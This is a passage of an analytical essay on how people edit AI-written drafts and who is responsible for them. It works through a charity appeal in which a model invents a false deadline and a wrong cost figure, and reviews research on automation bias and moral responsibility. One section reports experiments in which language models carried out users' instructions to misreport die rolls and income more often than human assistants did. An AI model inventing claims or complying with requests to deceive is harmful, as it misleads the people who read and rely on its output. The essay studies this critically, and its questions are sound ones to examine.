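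Disclosing the use of AI can't replace checking the message in any of these cases. If the food bank added "drafted with AI" under the false Friday deadline, most donors would probably still believe the deadline. With a more specific note, such as "I drafted this with AI and checked the figures against our accounts", donors would at least know what the fundraiser had done, although Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that they would still trust the message somewhat less.

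## Do people edit AI drafts enough to control what they say?

The largest experiment on how people edit AI drafts suggests that most people change little or nothing, even when told to make the text reflect their own opinion. Older research on automated cockpits helps explain why, and suggests what makes people check more carefully.

### Most writers change nothing

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, reports five studies in the UK with 2,939 writers and almost 20,000 readers. In the main study, 1,501 writers each gave their opinion on three political propositions by rating their agreement from 0 to 100, listing at least two reasons, and writing a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o, all now outdated) then generated a new paragraph from the rating,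 the reasons or the whole paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

The writers edited the AI version 23% of the time. Most of these edits were minor, with a median similarity of 0.96 between the edited and original text, where 1 means identical. In a paragraph of 120 words, that is roughly five changed words. When the writers then chose which paragraph they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone, they preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. Convenience probably doesn't explain this, since they had already written their own paragraph. When they preferred the AI version, they said about half the time that it reflected their opinion better.

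Writers may leave a paragraph unchanged because it already says what they think, so a low editing rate doesn't prove that they were careless. To find out how the paragraphs came across, the researchers asked 10,017 other people to rate them and didn't tell these raters that AI was involved. The researchers compared each writer's own paragraph with the AI version, including any edits, and left out cases where the writer had preferred their own.

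| What readers thought of the writing or the writer | Change with AI (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers were better educated and richer. All 29 impressions the researchers measured shifted by more than chance would explain, and the directions were similar across the three models.

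Röttger and colleagues found that the AI paragraphs gave readers a less accurate impression of the writers than the writers' own paragraphs did. To test whether the AI had simply conveyed people's opinions better, they compared readers' impressions with what the writers had reported about themselves, such as how confident they were.

The shift was smaller when the writer gave the model more material. Across the 20 impressions measured on a 100-point scale, it averaged 10.5 points when the model received only the writer's rating and 10.2 when it received the reasons. It fell to 6.0 when the model improved the writer's full paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote it. A fundraiser who writes a rough email first will therefore probably keep more control over the result than one who types in a few notes, though even a rewrite changes how they come across. AI also made the least confident-sounding writers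 seem 18.3 points more confident, but those who already sounded confident only 2.6 points more so. If a fundraiser sounds hesitant because the food bank's plans are uncertain, AI could remove that hesitation.

### Warning the writer or changing the draft

On a scale from 0 to 100, the writers' average acceptance was 80.8 for AI making their writing seem clearer and 35.0 for AI making their political opinions seem more extreme. Yet they mostly didn't edit the paragraphs that made their opinions seem more extreme.

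One possible reason is that they didn't know about it. In a second study, 669 new writers did the same task, and most of them had to acknowledge a pop-up message before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. Some messages warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, some mentioned its effect on clarity, and some did both. None of them reliably changed how often people edited or which version they preferred. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably isn't the reason. But the warnings were general, so writers still had to work out which words made the paragraph too strong. Highlighting those words might have had more effect.

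The researchers then tried to fix the drafts themselves. Adding 113 words to the prompt, telling the model to preserve the writer's position, made no significant difference. A method called reranking worked better. It used two reward models trained on the readers' ratings from the main study. One predicted how readers would place an AI paragraph on the 0 to 100 scale of agreement, and the other used the writer's list of reasons to predict where readers would place the writer's own paragraph. The language model produced ten candidate paragraphs, and the program chose the one with the lowest value of:

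w × |δ|, where δ = |f(y) − 50| − |g(b) − 50|

Here f(y) is the predicted position of candidate y, and g(b) is the predicted position of the writer's own paragraph, based on their reasons b. Since 50 is neutral, δ is how much more extreme the candidate seems than the writer. The weight w is 0.688 if δ is positive and 0.448 otherwise, because more writers objected to seeming too extreme than to seeming too moderate. Suppose the predicted position of the writer's own paragraph is 70. A candidate at 76 has a δ of 6 and scores 4.1, while one at 62 has a δ of −8 and scores 3.6. The program would choose the candidate at 62 because its score is lower, even though it is slightly further from the writer's position.

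Reranking cut the shift towards extreme opinions by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers liked the results less, preferring the AI version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The chosen paragraphs also did less to make the writers seem confident, clear and knowledgeable. Readers who find a paragraph confident also tend to find it extreme, so it is hard to reduce one without the other. AI companies therefore have little commercial reason to offer the more faithful drafts.

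Röttger and colleagues name several limits to their results. The most important is that participants had little at stake. People who could lose a donor or a job over a paragraph may read it more carefully and edit it more. All the participants were in the UK, all the texts were political opinions, and newer models may shift readers' impressions in other ways. The paragraphs also weren't meant to test fact-checking, so we can't tell much from the 23% figure about how often a fundraiser would notice the false Friday deadline.

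### Drafts that change the writer's mind

Someone who edits a draft until it matches their opinion may still be influenced by it, because their opinion may change while they edit. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the writers' answers to a survey about social media afterwards.

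According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased, and the team found a similar effect on a second topic. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said co-writing feels like expressing your own thoughts with some help. An experiment cited in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) found a related effect on what people write, though not necessarily on what they believe. People wrote more positive reviews when the model's suggestions were skewed positive, and more negative ones when they were skewed negative.

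*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation, based on 1,291 co-writing sessions and interviews with 19 participants. People often began reading the suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas. They then spent much of their effort deciding whether to accept suggestions, and they built on the ideas they accepted. They felt in full control because they could always edit the final text. The food bank's fundraiser can reject the Friday sentence, but by then the draft may already have influenced their judgment. Someone who starts from a draft full of urgency might come to feel that the charity's situation is urgent, and then find nothing wrong with the tone.

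Writing down the reasons for an appeal before opening the draft could help a fundraiser, who can then compare the draft with those reasons. None of these studies tested this advice, though it fits the explanation.

People do notice that text written with AI feels less like theirs. In *Who Owns the Text?* by Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), 176 people wrote an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with an AI writing coach. Their sense of ownership was about 0.85 to 1.0 points lower, on a 7-point scale, for the two texts written with AI. Some of this difference could be due to the task, since people may feel closer to an email than to a business proposal. Tailoring the suggestions to a sample of the person's earlier writing raised ownership by about 0.43 points, but people also used about 5 percentage points more of the AI's text, so feeling that a text is your own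 is a poor guide to how much of it you wrote.

Style is the part of a message that editors seem to lose most easily. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, trained programs to recognise who had written a message, then measured how much worse the programs did after an AI model had rewritten it:

Loss = accuracy on the original messages − accuracy on the rewritten messages

One program correctly identified which of 20 people had written a workplace email about 71% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. After a model rewrote the emails for clarity and professionalism, this fell to about 19%. Asking the model to keep the author's voice did not prevent most of the drop, while asking it only to correct grammar and spelling caused a much smaller one. The test measures whether a computer can recognise the author, and a donor who has known the fundraiser for years may rely on other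 things, such as a shared joke. The main rewriting model was very small, although two commercial models had similar effects on blog posts.

### Why errors get through

Researchers studied how people supervise automated systems long before language models could write emails. They call the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it automation bias. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone fails to notice a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, someone follows the system's wrong advice without checking it, or despite other evidence. Sending the false Friday deadline would be a commission error. Suppose the donor had written in October to say that her husband had died. If the draft didn't mention his death and the fundraiser didn't check her earlier messages, that would be an omission error, even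 if every sentence in the email were true.

In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students did a simplified flying task that included responding to 100 events on a screen. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers had told them that the aid was sometimes wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

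The aid still improved their performance overall, from about 84 correct responses to 89, because it was usually right. That also makes automation bias hard to get rid of. Someone who has read 30 good drafts has learned that checking is mostly wasted effort, so they could miss a false deadline in the thirty-first.

Even people who do overrule an AI system often overrule it at the wrong time. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right in 75% of trials and wrong in 25%. They overrode it in 30.5% of all trials, made up of 20.8 percentage points where it was right and 9.7 where it was wrong. That works out as follows:

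- They rejected 20.8/75, or 28%, of the correct advice.
- They rejected 9.7/25, or 39%, of the incorrect advice.

They therefore accepted 61% of the bad advice. They correctly accepted or rejected advice in about 64% of trials, but would have been right in 75% if they had accepted all of it. Changing how the advice was presented and whether it was explained affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. If the fundraiser caught false claims at the same 39% rate, and caught each one independently, they would correct both false claims in a draft containing two only 15% of the time.

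Writing may be different. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most research on overreliance has used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers. An email has no fixed list of options, and a fundraiser usually has more time than a pilot. But Skitka's students had the correct reading on the same screen, while a fundraiser has to find the accounts to check a draft.

The closest evidence on drafts comes from *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), which studied audio description, the narration that tells blind and low-vision people what is happening in a video. Thirty novices wrote some descriptions from scratch and edited two kinds of AI draft, one from a simple prompt and a better one from a prompt that included professional guidelines. They deleted and rewrote more of the poorer drafts, and worked faster on the better ones. They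 also improved the drafts by adding missing information and adjusting the timing. But the existing wording sometimes led them to adjust a sentence they should have replaced, and they didn't always correct subtle inaccuracies.

This suggests that people will edit less carefully as models improve, because they rewrite obviously bad drafts but have little reason to look closely at good ones. If the models of 2026 make fewer mistakes than those in these experiments, the remaining mistakes may be harder to find. The £20 figure is more dangerous than the Friday deadline because it sounds like something a food bank would say, so an editor is less likely to question it.

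### Editing when more is at stake

Doctors who use AI to draft replies to patients have much stronger reasons to check the drafts than volunteers in an online study. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. In trials at real clinics, clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly all of those needed editing before sending. The drafts were usually longer than the clinicians' own replies. Many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden, but measurements of time saved were inconsistent.

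Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with real ones. One of them, Sarah Preum, said that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one". The team concluded that doctors may spend more time editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

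In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), small-business workers in Kenya and Nigeria also said they rarely used AI output unchanged when accuracy or their reputation mattered. Some checked it against laws and government reports. One manager let AI help analyze financial decisions but refused to let it make them without the manager's involvement. These are the workers' own accounts, and they may check less when they are busy than they said in interviews.

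People therefore do seem to edit more when the stakes are higher. The 23% editing rate is probably too low an estimate for doctors and lawyers, but it is less clear that it is too low for the food bank. A wrong dose can kill a patient, and the patient will often come back with questions, while a donor who gives £20 because of a false deadline will probably never find out. Even a doctor who edits heavily might shorten a draft and make it less formal but miss the one wrong sentence, and these clinical findings don't include a count of the errors that got through.

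### Does being held accountable make people check?

One practical argument for holding senders responsible is that it should make them more careful. If it doesn't, it might still settle who is to blame for a false claim, but it would do less to protect donors from such claims.

Experiments on accountability give mixed results. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier flight simulation in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in *Automation bias*, holding them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. A difference appeared only when the researchers looked afterwards at which pilots already felt accountable for how they worked. That result is encouraging but hard to interpret, since conscientious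 pilots might both feel accountable and check their instruments.

Kupfer and colleagues ran an experiment in which people chose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Some received general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers expected the messages about errors and responsibility to increase checking, but only the message about errors did. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants.

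Skitka had found something similar in a second flying experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. All of them received one of three kinds of training:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed (out of 6) |
| --- | --- |
| You can check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| People tend to make these errors, and here is how to avoid them | 2.59 |

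The third group did better than the other two, but the order to check made no detectable difference on its own. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions didn't help, and neither did adding a second crew member. None of these measures reduced omission errors. Even the best-trained group followed more than two of the six wrong instructions.

The failure of the second crew member suggests that having a colleague glance over each email may not solve the problem for a charity. Two people can each assume that the other has checked. In the first flying experiment, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility also followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Some newer evidence suggests that a colleague can help in a different way. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), people who wrote code with both an AI system and a human partner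 used less AI-generated code than those who had only the AI. They also felt most responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions when their partner could see how they were using it. One said that if someone were watching her prompts, she would try to understand the code before pasting it. The researchers measured how responsible people felt and how much AI code they used, which doesn't show how many errors they caught.

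Accountability can also make people rely on software more. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers who have to justify a decision may expect others to value an algorithm's advice for its objectivity. A fundraiser might similarly find it easier to defend "the approved tool suggested it" than a personal judgement that went wrong. Much depends on what the organisation asks afterwards, because a manager who asks where the £20 figure came from gives the fundraiser a reason to find out, while asking how many emails went out encourages speed.

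Telling people that they are responsible seems to be a weak way to make them check, and telling them how the system fails works better. Most of this evidence comes from flying tasks and hiring decisions, and participants in the two most informative experiments faced no serious consequences. The threat of losing a job could well have a larger effect than a sentence in the instructions. In a model cited in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and related experiments found that explanations reduced overreliance only if they made checking easier or more worthwhile. For the food bank, a one-page summary of its actual costs might prevent more false claims than a stern policy.

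### What editing adds to persuasiveness

There is little evidence on whether a fundraiser's careful editing makes an AI-drafted email more effective. In the last of Röttger and colleagues' studies, 7,996 people rated their agreement with political propositions before and after reading paragraphs from the main study. The AI versions, including any edits, moved readers 1.41 points further than the writers' own paragraphs. But writers had left most of the AI paragraphs unchanged, so the difference mainly reflects what the AI added. To measure the effect of editing, researchers would need to compare each edited draft with the same draft before the edits.

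The AI paragraphs' persuasive advantage came almost entirely from those that had changed readers' impressions most. The researchers picked the 200 pairs of paragraphs with the largest differences in impressions and the 200 with the smallest. In the first group, the AI paragraphs were 2.87 points more persuasive than the human ones, while in the second there was no significant difference. Trust followed the same pattern. In another study, 802 readers could keep 20p or send some of it to a paragraph's supposed writer, who would receive three times the amount and could return a share. Readers sent 2.49p more for AI paragraphs than for human ones in the first group, but only 0.58p more in the second.

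Röttger and colleagues take this to mean that the distortion makes AI text more persuasive. The result could also be explained by weak writing in the original paragraphs. Their main study found that AI changed readers' impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the high-distortion group probably contained more weak human paragraphs. Almost any competent rewrite would then have been more persuasive. The researchers selected the two groups by their ratings and didn't assign the distortion at random, so the data can't fully separate the two explanations.

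If the researchers are right, a fundraiser who edits a draft to say what they actually think may make it slightly less persuasive. Under the other explanation, a fundraiser who already writes well has little to gain from the AI version. *When Stereotypes GTG* describes a study in which people relied on a model's suggestions to different degrees, depending on their earlier experience with such a model in another language, but produced texts that were about equally persuasive. This suggests that the amount of AI text may not matter much.

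Correcting facts should reduce a message's persuasiveness even less, because false claims didn't make conversations more persuasive in earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The case for editing therefore depends mostly on how it affects the message's accuracy and the donor's trust, and only slightly on how it affects the size of the donation.

### A light edit and a thorough edit

The table below shows two ways of editing the food bank's draft. Suppose that the accounts show £20 feeds a family for three days, that the food bank has enough money to stay open, and that requests for food parcels have risen by a tenth since last winter.

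| Draft | Light edit | Thorough edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thank you so much for your amazing support. | Thank you so much for your kind support. | Thank you for your gift last March. |
| We know this winter may feel worrying for you too. | This winter may feel worrying for you too. | Removed, because the fundraiser doesn't know how the donor feels |
| £20 feeds a family for a week, so even a small gift helps. | £20 feeds a family for a week, so every gift helps. | £20 feeds a family for three days, so even a small gift helps. |
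| You helped local families last year, and we hope you will again. | Unchanged | Unchanged, after a look at the donor's record |
| Without more donations, we may have to close on Friday. | Without your help, we may have to close on Friday. | A tenth more people have asked us for food parcels this winter. |
| What would you like to know before you decide? | Do get in touch with any questions. | Unchanged |

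The light edit changes five of the six sentences and improves the tone, but it corrects neither false claim. The phrase "without your help" makes the Friday sentence worse by suggesting that the food bank's survival depends on this one donor. A fundraiser who made all these changes could sincerely say they had edited the email.

In the thorough edit, the correction to the £20 sentence replaces only "a week" with "three days". The fourth sentence is unchanged in both versions, but only the thorough editor knows that it is true. The number of changed words therefore can't show whether someone has checked a draft. Do and colleagues note that research on machine translation has found the same problem with counting changes, because a small change can take a lot of judgement and a large one can be mechanical.

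A thorough edit also reveals what the draft left out. When the fundraiser opens the donor's record to check the gift, they find the October letter about her husband's death, which they would not have discovered by rereading the draft. They may then decide to write a personal note without asking for money, or to leave her alone this winter.

Checking takes longer than rewording, but the food bank doesn't have to repeat all of it. Someone can work out the £20 figure once and use it in every appeal that winter, though each donor's record needs a separate check. According to *Think Before You Accept* (2026), most commercial AI writing tools let users accept suggestions in a batch. This may encourage people to accept claims without checking each one. A fundraiser who knows that models invent figures and dates can start by checking where each of those came from.

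## Why hold the person who sends the message fully responsible?

Duerr and Gloor's case for holding the sender responsible takes up three sentences near the end of their review. Duerr and Gloor argue as follows:

1. A computer system may lack crucial information, such as things that nobody has put into text.
2. It may therefore only be able to assist, by proposing techniques and changes of wording, and the persuader has to add the rest.
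3. The persuader will still be the one to edit and submit the message.
4. The persuader is therefore fully responsible for it.

The argument depends mainly on its third step. Duerr and Gloor don't say what the missing information is, and a model that can read a donor's letters may be missing much less of it than the software of 2021 was. If the sender's responsibility depended on what the model was missing, it would shrink as models were given more information. But a fundraiser who gives the model the donor's whole file still decides whether to send the email.

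That step is a fact about who does what, while the conclusion is a moral claim. The one doesn't follow from the other without help. A courier submits thousands of appeals and isn't responsible for what they say. Someone who edits and sends a message at gunpoint isn't fully responsible for it either. The courier can't read the letters, and the person at gunpoint can't safely refuse. To get from step 3 to step 4, Duerr and Gloor need something like these premises:

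- **Control:** the sender can change the message or stop it.
- **Knowledge:** the sender knows what the message says and whether it is true, or could find out.
- **Adoption:** the sender puts the message forward as their own.

### Control over the message

In *Precis of My Way* (2010), a summary of his work on moral responsibility, Fischer distinguishes two kinds of control. A driver has regulative control over a car if they could have steered it somewhere else. They have guidance control if they steer it where it actually goes, for their own reasons. Drivers usually have both, but Fischer imagines a car with a hidden fault that would make it veer right whatever the driver tried. A driver who doesn't know about the fault and turns right because they want to has guidance control but not regulative control, since the car could not have gone left. Fischer argues that moral responsibility requires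 only guidance control.

In the theory Fischer developed with Mark Ravizza, guidance control has two requirements. The process behind the action must respond to reasons, so that the same process would lead the person to act differently in a range of cases where they had good reason to. The process must also be the person's own, which rules out hypnosis and secret brain stimulation.

Suppose the food bank's software will send the email at five o'clock whatever the fundraiser decides, and the fundraiser doesn't know this. They read the draft at four, like it and press send. They have guided the email as the driver guided the car, so "it would have gone out anyway" is a poor excuse.

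The requirement to respond to reasons is harder to meet. A fundraiser who would have noticed and stopped a draft that began with the wrong donor's name is reviewing in a way that responds to at least some reasons. A fundraiser who approves every draft by reflex would approve a false deadline as readily as a true one, so their review gives them hardly any control over the content, although they did choose to review drafts that way.

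The fundraiser has no such control over which sentences the model produces, but they don't need it to be responsible. Fischer extends the account from actions to omissions and consequences, and leaving the Friday sentence in the email is an omission.

### The editor who didn't notice

The knowledge premise is the most contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of to deserve blame: what they are doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives. In its main example, John presses a button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he doesn't seem blameworthy unless his ignorance was his own fault.

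Similarly, a fundraiser who doesn't notice the false deadline knows that they are sending an appeal, but not that they are telling the donor something untrue. It seems unfair to blame them for an error they didn't know about.

The usual answer is that ignorance doesn't excuse people who are to blame for being ignorant. John might have thrown away the gym's instruction booklet without reading it, or walked past a warning sign. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", one that leaves a person unaware that what they do later is wrong. The fundraiser's benighting act would be failing to look at the accounts before sending the email.

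But we then have to ask whether the fundraiser is to blame for not looking. According to volitionists, including the philosophers Zimmerman and Rosen, that depends on whether the fundraiser knew they ought to look. If they didn't, we have to ask whether that ignorance was their fault, and so on. They are to blame only if these questions lead back to something they did while consciously believing it was wrong. Few fundraisers think "I ought to check this figure, but I won't." On this view, most editors who miss errors are blameless, and so are most people who do wrong without realising it.

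Most philosophers reject that conclusion, but they disagree about where the argument fails, and so about which fundraisers are responsible. Some accept a weaker kind of awareness, so a belief at the back of someone's mind, or a belief that there is a real risk of doing wrong, may be enough. A fundraiser who has seen a model invent figures before has such a belief even when they aren't thinking about it. FitzPatrick instead looks at the bad habits behind the ignorance, such as laziness, overconfidence and a lack of curiosity. On that view, a fundraiser who had the accounts to hand and never wondered where the £20 figure came from would be responsible.

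*Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) uses the term attributionism for the view that people are to blame for their ignorance whenever it comes from a lack of moral concern. This view is more lenient toward a caring fundraiser who makes a slip. Many philosophers with similar views also think that an action can show a lack of concern only if the person knows the plain facts of what they are doing.

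Capacitarians go further than any of these. They hold that a person who should and could have known better can be to blame, even if they cared and suspected no problem. In their best-known example, from Sher, Alessandra leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. This normally takes a few minutes, but this time she spends several hours dealing with a crisis and forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. She seems to be to blame, although she is fond of the dog and did nothing wrong when she left the car.

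According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levy and Talbert distrust this reaction because a terrible outcome can make people assume that someone didn't care. But Murray and colleagues found that people's judgements depended more on whether the person had had a proper chance to remember. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy objects that the volitionists' argument relies on too narrow an idea of control.

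This disagreement matters less for AI drafts than for John and his button. Most people who use language models have seen one make a mistake, so a fundraiser who sends an unchecked figure is usually taking a risk they know about. Most of these accounts would allow blame in that case, and volitionists would too if the fundraiser had consciously decided to skip a check they thought they owed the donor.

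A careful check can also fail. Suppose the fundraiser compares the £20 figure with the accounts, but the treasurer has entered the costs wrongly. The fundraiser did what anyone could reasonably ask and doesn't deserve blame. However, Fischer mentions a view on which being responsible means that others can legitimately ask you to explain your behaviour. In that sense the fundraiser is still responsible, because the donor can ask where the figure came from and expect a correction. "Fully responsible" is easiest to defend if it means that the sender must answer for every claim in the message. Whether they also deserve blame depends on what they knew and could reasonably have found out.

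### Putting a name to it

Fischer also says that people come to own the way they make decisions partly by taking responsibility for it. To do this, they have to believe, and not just say, that they are agents whose choices affect the world. This resembles adopting a text, except that they come to own a way of making decisions. Fischer admits that many philosophers dislike this part of the theory and says he could do without it if necessary.

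A better basis for the adoption premise is what the donor is entitled to assume. When the food bank's name appears under a sentence, the donor is entitled to assume that the food bank stands behind it, and the fundraiser knows this and relies on it. This doesn't depend on how the fundraiser feels about the text. Zhang and colleagues found that people feel less ownership of what they write with AI, but that feeling doesn't make a sender less responsible.

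A sender can pass on a message without vouching for its contents, for example by forwarding a draft to a colleague with the note "the model suggested this and I haven't checked it." Adding "drafted with AI" at the bottom of a charity appeal doesn't have the same effect, because the donor will still assume that the charity means what it says.

### Speeches, form letters and unread signatures

All three premises hold for a minister who delivers a ghostwritten speech. If the speech promises a new hospital, the minister has made that promise, and few people would accept "my speechwriter put that in" as an excuse. The minister could have read the line beforehand and cut it, but said it aloud instead.

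The comparison with AI isn't exact, since a speechwriter can refuse to write a lie, can ring the health department to check a number, and may lose their job over a bad mistake. The minister therefore has some reason to trust the speech. A fundraiser has less reason to trust a draft from a model that has never seen the accounts, so they have more to check and are no less responsible for what they send.

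The speechwriter is also to blame if they knew the promise was false. In *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999) compare an artist who paints a persuasive billboard for a client with a programmer who builds persuasive software to order. They argue that the programmer is even more accountable, because the software goes on to interact with the people it persuades, but they don't suggest that this excuses the client.

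Form letters show why the control premise is needed. Suppose a council clerk fills in names on a standard letter and posts it, but isn't allowed to change the wording. If the letter misstates the rules on parking fines, most of the responsibility belongs to the manager who approved the wording, though a clerk who notices the mistake should still tell someone. The clerk submitted the letter and, by adding names, edited it, but didn't decide what it said or whether it went out. Duerr and Gloor's phrase "edit and submit" therefore has to mean having real power to change the message.

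Suppose a head teacher signs 30 job references drafted by a deputy, without reading them. One falsely says that the candidate has a teaching qualification. The head didn't know what the reference said but could easily have found out, and by signing it, the head vouched for it to the employer. Not reading the letter is like throwing away the gym's booklet. If the deputy had swapped the page after the head read it, the head would have a good excuse, because reading carefully would have made no difference. Responsibility therefore depends on what a reasonable check would have revealed. Rereading the food bank's email isn't enough, because the fundraiser would see the claim about Friday but not that it is false.

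### Practical reasons

Even someone who doubts these theories of blame might want the sender to be responsible because of what that achieves. The sender can usually stop a false claim more cheaply than anyone else. The developer can make invented figures rarer, but can't see the food bank's accounts. Donors can't see them either, and if they could, each would have to repeat the same work. On a simple calculation, a check is worth making if:

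c < p × L

Checking a claim is worthwhile if the check costs less than the chance that the claim is false multiplied by the harm it would do if sent. Suppose checking the deadline in a fundraising email takes £10 of the fundraiser's time, and a false deadline would lead donors to give £2,000 they would otherwise have kept. The check is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 1 in 200. For a single email that might bring in £20, the chance would have to be above one half. This standard is too lenient because it counts only money and ignores the donor's interest in not being deceived.

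This is an argument for giving the sender the job of checking. It doesn't show that the sender will check, and the experiments on pilots and recruiters suggested that simply telling people they are responsible has little effect.

The donor also needs someone to ask about the message. They know the food bank's name and can reply to the email, but they probably don't know which model wrote the draft or which company runs it.

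The model can't take the blame either. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander argue that computers aren't moral agents, because they can't form their own intentions or make their own choices. If a slot machine tempts people to gamble away their savings, the fault lies with the people who made it and bought it, and partly with the gamblers. That premise was easier to accept about the computers of 1999 than about current systems, which can plan and carry out long tasks. But the point about amends doesn't depend on that premise. A model can write an apology to the donor, but it can't give back the £20, and it has no standing with the donor to lose.

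Pope Leo XIV has made a similar case, writing in May 2026 that AI systems have no moral conscience and do not "bear responsibility for consequences" (reported in TheWrap, 2026). In October he told a meeting of AI scientists at the Vatican that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. Legal personhood is the status that lets a company own property, sign contracts and appear in court. If a model had it, the food bank could tell the donor to complain to the model about the false deadline, even though the model might have no money and no reason to care about the complaint.

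AFPBB News (2026), a Japanese news site, reported the Pope's view that the humans who develop AI agents should clearly answer for what those agents do. Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*, quotes a broader passage from the Pope's speech, about a shared responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" uses of AI. That responsibility could apply to a fundraiser as much as to an engineer, so the Pope's warning doesn't single out senders.

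In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List tentatively argues that AI systems might, under certain conditions, qualify as responsible agents with a limited form of legal personhood, much as companies do. Companies can be held responsible for their actions even though they aren't human, but a manager who knowingly approves a company's false advertisement is responsible too. Likewise, even if List is right about some AI systems, the fundraiser would be no less responsible for the email.

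### Vague requests and dishonest results

Handing a task to a machine can also make people less honest. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to report ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent for each point reported, so participants could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others gave the job to a machine in one of three ways. The first experiment had 597 participants. A second, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results.

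| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The researchers argue that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid thinking about how the machine will make that profit.

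In a further experiment, 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, as they would for a language model. About 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not clearly ask for more of it from machines than from human assistants. Across this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human assistants fully carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat, even though refusing cost them money, while the four language models fully carried out roughly 60% to 95%. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions was the most effective way to make the models cheat less. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and current models may refuse more often.

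These experiments are a fairly close parallel to a fundraiser's prompt, although no participant wrote a persuasive message. Someone who types "make this as persuasive as possible" is like a participant who turned the dial towards profit, in that neither asked for a lie. The prompt might still produce the false deadline, which a human ghostwriter would have been more likely to object to. However, the participants handed over the reporting itself, while the fundraiser can read the draft before sending it. If the sender is responsible for the text as well as the request, "I never asked for a deadline" is no excuse, because the sender could see the deadline in the draft.

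A draft might also make its editor less honest. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), people who read AI-written advice in favour of lying reported an average die roll of 4.99, compared with 4.22 for people who read no advice. Honest reports would have averaged about 3.5. Advice in favour of honesty made no difference. A fundraiser who sees a false deadline in a draft may therefore be more willing to use one than if they had written the message from scratch. The draft's influence makes the lapse easier to understand, but the fundraiser could still have deleted the sentence.

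### What the sender answers for

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander proposed eight principles for designers of persuasive software. Most also apply to people who send persuasive messages, and they help show what a sender is responsible for besides factual errors.

The simplest requirement is truthfulness. One principle is that persuasive technology must not misinform people to achieve its aim, even with good motives. For example, a bathroom scale might understate a teenage girl's weight to protect her from an eating disorder. If she eventually finds out, she will have less reason to trust any such device. A false deadline in a message would have the same fault, even if it helped feed more families.

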